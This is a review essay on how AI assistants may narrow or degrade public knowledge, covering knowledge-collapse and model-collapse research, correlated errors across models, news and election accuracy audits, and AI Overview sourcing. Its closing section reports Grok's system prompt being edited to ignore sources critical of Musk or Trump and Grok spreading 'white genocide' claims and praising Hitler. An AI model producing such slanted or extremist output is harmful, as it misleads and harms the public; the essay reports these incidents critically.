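Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing firms or teams that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting what their members contribute in public. They admit that this would not directly measure the quantity in the original model. They also define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues define it as the response to the payoff, so an estimate based on Kallel and El Louadi's definition can't simply be compared with the threshold of 4.

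Their other main objection is that AI can itself produce general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, a program whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. AI might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the same effort adds more to public knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this. In one extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, so the worst outcome is a low stock of knowledge rather than none. More accurate personal advice still shrinks the stock. But they hold AI's contribution constant while its advice improves. If both improved together, as they plausibly would, public knowledge could grow even if people made less effort. The growth rate of AI's own discoveries therefore matters as much as the elasticity, and it probably varies just as much by field. For example,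 a computer can check a mathematical proof, but finding out which herbicide works on a new weed takes a field trial.

The model also greatly simplifies the population. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each period contains one cohort of identical people, with no overlap between generations, and argues that including an older generation would change the results about stability. This seems a fair criticism, since people who already know a subject can keep teaching it after the incentive to learn it has weakened.

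Evidence against the model would include a field where people use accurate AI advice heavily but contribute as much to public knowledge as before, or people shifting the time they save to harder public problems. Stack Overflow shows little sign of that shift so far, since the number of advanced questions seems to have fallen too.

Kallel and El Louadi add that some reasoning may have moved to private chats or company wikis, where researchers can't see it. That would matter for the model, because the knowledge would still exist, but the public would lose access to it.

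They consider the model's most distinctive prediction to be that AI advice will eventually get worse as the general knowledge behind it declines. That is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't follow from the original equations, in which the accuracy of AI advice is a fixed number. In the model, advice about a particular case stays excellent even after collapse, when nobody has the general knowledge to use it. Steady AI accuracy would therefore not disprove the model.

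The model doesn't include the number of AI suppliers. *I* measures how widely people share what they learn, and *τ* is the same whether the advice comes from one company or a hundred. But competition could make the proposed remedy harder to carry out. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a company that deliberately made its advice less accurate would lose out to its rivals.

### When cheap answers leave out the rest

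Public knowledge could also narrow while people contribute as much as ever, if they all contribute the same things. Peterson (2024) models this possibility in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. The Decoder repeats one of his examples, in which someone asks what causes inflation and the AI answers "monetary policy". Monetary policy is one cause, but a person who stops there won't learn about others, such as an oil shortage.

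Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, learn from AI at a lower cost, or not learn at all. Traditional learning samples the whole curve, while AI samples only the middle and, in the default version, leaves out more than 40% of the curve. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.

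People in this model have a reason to resist the narrowing, because they earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable as they become scarcer. But people judge what each method is worth from earlier rounds, so they may notice this change too slowly. With a 20% discount on AI, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

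That figure depends heavily on how narrow the AI's answers are. When Peterson lets AI cover everything within two standard deviations of the average, which is nearly the whole curve, the effect almost disappears. Some evidence supports the direction of his assumption. For instance, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) studies which climate solutions AI models mention less often after the later stages of training. But nobody has shown that real assistants leave out anything like 40% of what is known.

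The result also depends on how new generations learn. If the same people remain throughout, public knowledge loses some of its tails and then stops shrinking. The loss builds up only if each generation assumes the knowledge it inherits is all there is, and AI then selects from the middle of that narrower range. Peterson notes that the generations could also be steps in a chain, such as an AI summary of an AI-written article that draws on Wikipedia pages edited with AI.

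A related simulation suggests when people might correct the problem. It starts from Rogers' paradox, a finding about populations in which some people learn for themselves and others copy them. Copying takes little effort, but it may leave the population no better off on average, because copiers can spread outdated information. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues added an AI that learns from the population's average and found that the paradox remained. The paradox went away when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

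People have a harder time correcting the kind of loss Peterson describes. A programmer usually finds out when copied code doesn't work, but someone who hears only about monetary policy may never notice that anything is missing.

Software that detects AI-written text might not reveal a loss of public knowledge, because a person can write the text after a model has chosen what to cover. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films for an article on the best movie of all time, then writes the article personally. A similar problem arises when writers all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce such articles in bulk.

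Peterson's model has a single source of AI answers, so it doesn't account for the number of suppliers. A hundred suppliers would make no difference if they all favoured the same middle part of the curve. If each one left out something different, their answers together might cover most of the curve, but only people who consulted several would benefit directly. The model would look doubtful if people who started using assistants went on to read and cite a wider range of sources than similar people who didn't.

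### When models learn from other models

AI developers train their models partly on text from the web, and some of that text now comes from earlier models. Training on this text can cause "model collapse", a term Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They published their best-known account of it in 2024, and *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their findings. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events in the original data, and in late collapse its output becomes so narrow that it no longer resembles that data.

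A normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, is enough to show the mechanism. Draw *n* numbers from the curve, calculate their average and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then throw the numbers away, draw *n* more from the new curve and repeat. If each variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, the expected variance shrinks each time by a factor of

1 − 1/n

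With 100 numbers per generation, this leaves 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance, after 100 generations. The tails lose far more than the middle. About one number in 22 on the original curve is more than two standard deviations from the average, but with 37% of the variance, only about one in 1,000 is that far out.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 numbers per generation, about 99% of the variance remains after 100 generations. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows mathematically that no fixed sample size prevents eventual collapse when each generation's output replaces all the real data. The paper also finds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

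The result therefore depends on developers throwing the original data away, which they have no obvious reason to do. Books and web pages from before ChatGPT still exist, and AI companies have copies of many of them.

### Does keeping the old data solve the problem?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two ways of training a series of simple statistical models. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each model is trained on the real data and all the synthetic data generated so far, the error stays below a fixed limit.

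The reason is that each new batch of synthetic data makes up a smaller part of the total. In generation *G* it is 1/G of the data, so it adds error in proportion to 1/G². The total error, compared with training on the real data alone, is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to other kinds of statistical model. The real data also make up only 1/G of the total, so their share falls towards zero as G grows, but the error stays limited.

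*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that if any lasting share of the training data is low-quality synthetic text, adding more data eventually stops improving the model. *Context Collapse* reports that a share as small as 0.1% can have this effect.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things, as *Position* (2025) explains. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses it for errors that grow without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for errors that stop shrinking. A model could avoid the first problem and still have the second. The second may be very mild, since the minimum error in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on the square of the synthetic share, so a share ten times smaller makes the minimum a hundred times smaller.

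Total collapse of AI models therefore looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data. Models have kept improving since 2022 even as AI-written text has spread across the web, which is evidence against a rapid collapse. This improvement is weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because most tests measure skills that many people want. A better check would be to ask successive models about obscure facts that were on the web before 2022. If newer models answered as accurately as older ones, any early collapse would be too small to matter.

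Old data can't cover new events, however. Models need new human contributions for those, so the statistical solution doesn't address the incentives that worry Acemoglu and colleagues.

Developers can also try to filter AI-written text out of new data. This probably adds to established firms' advantage over newcomers, since much of the text they already hold predates ChatGPT and needs no filtering.

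Models can also reuse their own output without being retrained. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve pages it wrote, and *RAG Collapse* finds in simulations that its answers then collapse. Keeping old training data doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from current search results.

### One model or sixteen

The original work on model collapse followed one model learning from its own output, so it did not test whether the number of suppliers matters. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its own part and then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled the new text, divided it among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds.

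They scored each model by how well it predicted real Wikipedia text that it hadn't trained on. A single model did best at first, because it had all the data. It stayed ahead on average over the first three rounds with one of the two model families, and over the first two with the other. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best. The group of sixteen started badly, since each model had so little text, but it improved over time while the single model deteriorated.

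Hodel and West suggest that they got this result because models with different training make different errors and can partly correct one another. The result held when they replaced a tenth of the synthetic text with real text in every round. It was stronger with somewhat larger models, which collapsed faster when used alone.

This is the most direct evidence that the number of models matters, but the experiment was very different from the real market. The models had at most about 350 million parameters, while today's leading ones probably have thousands of times more. Each model also started with text that none of the others had. Real developers train on much of the same web, so sixteen companies might behave more like two or three of the models in the experiment. And a mix with 10% real text is still mostly synthetic, which may be far worse than what developers actually train on.

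Theory points in a similar direction. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that collect people's beliefs and feed them back to the population. In their model, local systems, which learn from nearby people or from data on one topic, improve learning in every environment. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. The model also shows that a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning, however its developers weight the training data.

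Neither study is about ownership itself. In the studies' models, breaking up a dominant firm would help only if its successors learned from different people or material. A large firm could get some of the same benefit by training specialised models, though the results would be weaker at first, as Hodel and West found when they divided the data.

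## Do AI answers make what people know more alike?

Hodel and West's result supports having several AI suppliers, but only if their models really differ. Even if every model answered each question the same way, people might still learn different things because they ask different questions.

Worries about sameness often mix up three quantities:

- how alike the answers of different models are
- how varied one person's reading is
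- how much different people know in common

AI answers can increase what each person knows while reducing what the group knows. If a hundred gardeners each read one web page about clover, and every page recommends a different remedy, each gardener knows one remedy and the group knows a hundred. If they instead ask AI assistants that all list the same five remedies, each gardener knows five and can discuss them with any of the others, but the group knows only those five.

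Public debate can benefit when more people know the same things. Residents can hardly discuss a proposed herbicide ban if only a few of them have heard of it. But losing the 95 remedies does harm if one of them works better than the five that remain, because nobody is left to mention it.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose three assistants each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are all wrong together on

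0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of questions. At least two of them are wrong on 2.8%, so a person who asks all three and goes with the majority does much better than a person who asks one. If all three brands run the same model, they are all wrong on 10% of questions, and asking a second assistant achieves almost nothing.

The errors of real models partly coincide. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and measured the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one model's errors doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.46 for models from different providers and 0.53 for models from the same one.

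For two assistants with the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With an error rate of 10%, Chen's correlations give the following results.

| Two assistants | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1% |
| Different providers | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Same provider | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Same model | 1 | 10% |

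A second assistant from another company would therefore be right on about half of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with nine-tenths if their errors were independent. A different model from the first assistant's company would provide most of the benefit of using another company's.

Chen also ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), which would practically never happen if their errors were independent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of problems, so pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail together. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an automatic grader may have marked a few correct answers wrong. The work is a preprint by a single author at a company.

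### The same wrong answers

When two AI models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so consulting a second assistant may not reveal the first one's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice tests. Across 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

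Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers choose wrong options that will tempt people. Two students who both missed a question would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance, and Kim and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

Among the 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 to 14 points more often. In the larger collection, company and accuracy mattered about equally. As models improve, they may stop making their individual mistakes but keep making those that come from misleading material they all train on. Faulty questions could also explain part of the pattern, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong.

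Independent suppliers are hard to count. In the smaller collection, a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was less reliable than the best single model. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. Weak models would lower the majority's score in any case, but the models that failed also tended to choose the same wrong option, doing so 87% of the time.

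For numerical estimates, a simple formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If *N* estimates have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that estimate hard-to-find quantities. Thirty estimates with that correlation are worth 1.65 independent ones. A hundred would be worth 1.68, and no number of them could exceed 1.69. In this case, a hundred suppliers with models of the same kind would add almost nothing to what two or three provide.

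Human forecasters also make correlated errors, but those of AI assistants appear to be more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts of 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, the three assistants are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is probably too large for the different questions to explain fully.

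### Questions with many good answers

Agreement among AI answers is good when a question has one correct answer, but more of a concern when it has many. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 requests with many possible answers from real conversations with chatbots, then put 100 of them to a wide range of models, 50 times each. They compared the replies using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are very close in meaning.

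The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some replies shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise an imaginary iPhone case. Most replies to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, although they describe this as a reference for scale and not a matched baseline. Any two replies to the same request share a subject and a format, even if a person wrote both. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.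 The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so an average in that range is weak evidence that models share ideas.

Some of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs from the same model in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also agree that models favour a few ideas. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the earlier replies they reanalysed.

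Whether people would be more original is still unknown. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and many people might choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot study with paid volunteers, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the replies came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people, and found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That makes real convergence likely, though its size is still in dispute.

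AI models also tend to repeat the same answers to factual requests. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein. When the researchers asked ten times for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they always got Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200. Euclid's proof serves anyone who wants just one, but if many users all receive it, fewer of them may come across other proofs and learn different techniques. Asking for several answers recovered some of the variety.

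### More varied than before, less varied than the web

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety on a much larger scale. They asked 27 models for information on 155 topics, split the replies into about 70 million separate claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the effective number of different claims is

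exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and the other three make up 5% each, the score is 1.8, because a reader would rarely encounter those three.

On this measure, variety increased in most of the model families between late 2022 and 2025, which suggests that models don't inevitably become narrower with each generation. Letting a model retrieve web pages also increased variety, while larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Every system still scored below the text of the top 40 pages from a Google search, which Wright and colleagues used for comparison.

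Retrieval helped more for the United States than for some other countries, because the available sources on American topics were more varied. On subjects specific to one country, the models' own knowledge also resembled English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language. Knowledge that exists mainly in smaller languages may therefore be at greater risk than these averages suggest.

To find out which ideas disappear, Peter and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They asked eight families of open models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, wording the question 64 ways. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and political change and alternative economic systems less often. In a similar test on poverty,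 they mentioned universal basic income more often and reforms to landlordship or pensions less often.

The paper describes renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear in large post-trained models, but this figure is a ratio of odds. If a solution already appeared in half of all answers, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise it to about 98%, which is less than double. In many prompts, the researchers also asked for a single best solution in one sentence, so they were partly requesting a short, conventional answer. More importantly, models from different developers mostly moved in the same direction. Nuclear power was an exception, becoming rarer in the open models but appearing often in low-cost models from leading companies. A model built specially for climate questions kept more of the original variety, so suppliers can preserve it if they choose.

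### An experiment at The Washington Post

These studies examine models, so they can't show what people end up reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that measured what people read. The title refers to the worry that algorithms confine each person to a narrow range of information and leave the public with little in common.

The Washington Post ran the experiment on 37,561 readers of its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before it launched an AI search feature. When a reader first searched the site, the Post assigned that person's browser at random to one of two groups. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw ordinary search results. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles.

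Lee and colleagues sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics. They defined shared topics as the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group. Each opened article or displayed answer counted as one unit of consumption, divided among its topics. They assigned topics to each answer by averaging the topics of the articles it cited.

The results depend heavily on whether the AI answers themselves count as reading. The table's figures for per-reader variety and popularity cover only people with at least two items.

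| Measure | Ordinary search | AI answers, counting answers and articles | AI answers, counting opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units on shared topics per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, per reader | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Effective number of topics, all readers together | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |

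When AI answers are included, total consumption rose by 82%, so people could consume more on shared topics and still spread their attention over more topics. Consumption rose by 69% on shared topics and by 95% on the other 44, so shared topics became a smaller part of the total. Pairs of readers also had more in common across all the topics.

Most of this disappears if only opened articles count. Shared topics reached slightly fewer people, and the variety of each person's reading hardly changed. Reading still shifted modestly towards less popular topics. Lee and colleagues couldn't explain this shift by what people searched for or by which articles the search offered.

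### How much does an answer count?

The measure counts a displayed answer the same as an opened article. Answers made up 42% of the AI group's measured consumption but only about 6% of the words it received. Nobody knows how many readers read each answer or article.

Lee and colleagues tested other weights for an AI answer relative to an article. If an answer counts as half an article, consumption of shared topics rises by about 35%. Weighting by length would make an answer worth roughly a tenth of an article and reduce the increase to about 8%, but length is an imperfect guide because a good summary can convey the main point of a long article in a few lines. Time spent on article and search pages, which doesn't depend on these weights, rose by 20%. The true increase in what people learned is therefore probably well below 82%, but unlikely to be zero.

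A test of what readers remembered would have been more informative. Topics are also a coarse measure of knowledge, because two people who read the same paragraph about immigration get the same emphasis and omissions as well as the same topic. The experiment didn't analyse the wording of answers for such effects.

The random assignment has a weakness too. The Post did not disclose the code it used to assign people, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. The experiment also took place around an American presidential election, but the main findings held when Lee and colleagues left out political topics.

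A more serious limit is that every answer drew on the archive of one newspaper, the Post. Readers who saw AI answers opened articles on 18% fewer topics per search, but they searched 29% more often, so the number of topics per reader rose by 6%. All those extra searches stayed on the Post's own site. The experiment on Google's summaries found no clear sign that people searched more to make up for the lost clicks. Lee and colleagues warn that on a service such as Google, people might read about more topics while the service keeps the extra searches and sends readers to only a few publishers.

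### Which sites the answers cite

The sites that AI answers cite could be concentrated even if the topics are varied. In Pew's study of searches from March 2025, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17% of the links in ordinary results, so by this measure the summaries were no more concentrated than the ordinary results. The three sites would add at most 225 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of the summaries' citations, which would happen if one of them received the whole 15%.

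Counting the websites a summary cites can understate or overstate how many independent views it draws on. Millions of people write on Reddit, so one site may contain many independent views. But several news sites may carry the same agency report, and a summary that cites all of them has only one source.

News is more concentrated than the web as a whole. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. About 9% led to news sites, and a few outlets received a large share of these. However, the companies' systems tended to cite different outlets, so having more suppliers probably does bring variety in this respect. The questions came from people who had chosen to compare AI systems on a public website, so they may not represent ordinary searches.

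Neither study shows how many people followed the links. A site can appear in thousands of answers and still receive few readers.

### Scientists who use AI

Research on scientific publishing covers a longer period. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But as a whole, research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

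A likely explanation is that AI works best where data is already plentiful. Scientists who want results therefore have good reason to choose problems with plenty of data, even if their field would gain more from work on neglected ones. But the study is observational, so AI may not have caused all of the narrowing. Subjects with plenty of data may have attracted both AI and ambitious researchers. The 4.6% difference is also small, and it could reverse if AI makes it cheaper to gather data on neglected subjects.

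Most of these papers used specialised machine-learning methods, many of them from long before ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of asking an assistant for research ideas. It is also weak evidence about market concentration, because researchers often built or adapted such tools themselves. If they chose the same problems because of the data, having more AI companies would not have changed their choices.

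### Why the findings conflict

The studies of models mostly find similar responses, while the Post experiment found both more variety and more common ground. The results differ partly because Jiang, Kirsten, Peter and their colleagues gave models the same requests repeatedly, so any variety had to come from the models. In the Post experiment, thousands of people asked their own questions, and the search system found different articles for them.

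The studies also compare AI answers with different amounts of reading. Wright and colleagues compared them with 40 web pages, which hardly anyone would read in full. Readers in the Post's control group opened fewer than two articles each on average after their first search. A summary of five articles therefore draws on far fewer sources than the 40 pages, but more than the average reader in the control group opened.

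The Post experiment counted topics, while most of the model studies counted ideas or claims within a topic. A person might use AI to read about inflation, immigration and lawn care instead of inflation alone, and get the most conventional account of each. In that case, both sets of findings would be correct. Peterson's model of narrowing concerns the ideas that such accounts leave out, so the Post's results don't refute it.

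None of these studies directly tests whether a market with more suppliers would leave the public knowing a wider range of things. An experiment could give everyone in one group the same assistant, a second group assistants from many different companies, and a third group only ordinary search. After several months, researchers could test each person and count the different facts and explanations each group knew collectively. The correlations in Chen's data suggest that the group with many assistants would know only a little more than the group with one, unless the companies had trained their models on different material or retrieved from different sources.

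## What happens when a widely used system is wrong or is steered?

People who rely on the same assistant share its mistakes, so it matters how often it makes them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of this. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", came from real audiences. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

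In the study, 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing, usually because the cited source didn't support the claim or the assistant gave no source.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

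Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. The assistants hardly differed on accuracy alone, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Many of these errors involved outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply.

The 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely make. According to Search Engine Journal, many broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on AI systems for the test. The judges worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience, and nobody rated search results or newspaper articles in the same way. The study therefore can't show whether assistants are worse than what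 people would otherwise read.

The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the BBC's part of the later one. The true improvement may be larger, since the first test used paid versions of most of the assistants and the second used free ones. But ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate.

EBU members wanted to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the 2025 figures.

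A newer test gave much better results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes how, for two weeks in February 2026, researchers gave six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day, drawn from that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Assistants have probably improved, but listing possible answers makes a question easier. A multiple-choice test also can't detect invented quotations, and the EBU and BBC found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the answers that contained any.

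### Wrong dates before an election

Two tests before the November 2026 US midterm elections produced very different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven AI products, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight chatbots, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* (2026). An earlier Forum AI test of four chatbots put the figure at nearly 36%, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports.

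The two groups asked different questions and probably counted errors differently. A long answer with one wrong detail may count the same as one that is wrong throughout. In Forum AI's test, for instance, Claude confused a congressman with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent.

Mistakes about how to vote are more serious. The non-profit found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about voting procedures, and judged that 5.9% could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or out of date on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Asked about a district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

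### Does the cited page support the answer?

Google argues that AI Overviews are less likely than other AI products to invent things, because they draw on web pages. Xu and colleagues checked this on searches trending in the United States in March and April 2026. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited. Human judges agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

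| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements | 1.4% |

By this count the sources fail to support 11% of claims. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read posts on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, so correct claims looked wrong. Overviews about health did best, with support for almost 95% of their claims.

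A typical Overview contains about 13 claims, so even a low error rate per claim affects many Overviews. In this sample, 58% had at least one unsupported claim. A supported claim can still be false, because an Overview can accurately repeat an incorrect page.

The cited pages were fairly good. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score for news sites that runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings by experts and the public. Cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results, half of which led to social media or similar platforms. But the top-ranked link averaged 0.78, slightly better than the 0.74 for Overviews on the same searches, so a person who would have clicked the first result gained nothing in source quality from the summary. Better sources wouldn't remove most of the errors, because claims drawn from credible sites were about as likely to lack support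 as the others.

### The same mistake in front of everyone

Bad advice on a gardening website harms only that site's readers, and other sites may contradict it. Google's AI Overviews have two billion monthly users. If each user saw just one Overview a month, containing 13 claims, and cited pages contradicted 2.7% of those claims, users would see about 700 million contradicted claims a month. Most would be trivial, and the 2.7% rate comes from trending searches, which aren't typical of all searches. But even a tenth of that rate would mean about 70 million contradicted claims a month.

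The size of an AI system also affects how its errors are distributed across the public. Suppose 100 million voters ask for a registration deadline, and each AI system has a 1% chance of giving the wrong date. If they all use one system, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets the wrong date and a 1% chance that all of them do. If they divide equally among a hundred systems that err independently, an average of one million get the wrong date, the same average as with one system, but the number almost never exceeds five million. An election can survive many small errors more easily than one that reaches every voter. Real models share some of their errors, so the actual market lies between these two cases.

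Critics also have more trouble finding an assistant's errors than a website's, because an assistant answers in private and may give a different answer the next day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, documents such changes. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the charity asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. They were usually right, but several switched between the correct year and a wrong one when asked when England last won a major football trophy. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

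Readers may have little reason to check a system's answers. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of people who don't use them for news. A large supplier can improve everyone's next answer with a single repair, but the repair doesn't reach people who have already read the wrong answer.

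### Instructions from the owner

A company can change an assistant's answers on purpose by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI apologised and said that a code update had left old instructions active for 16 hours,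 which led Grok to imitate extremist posts on X.

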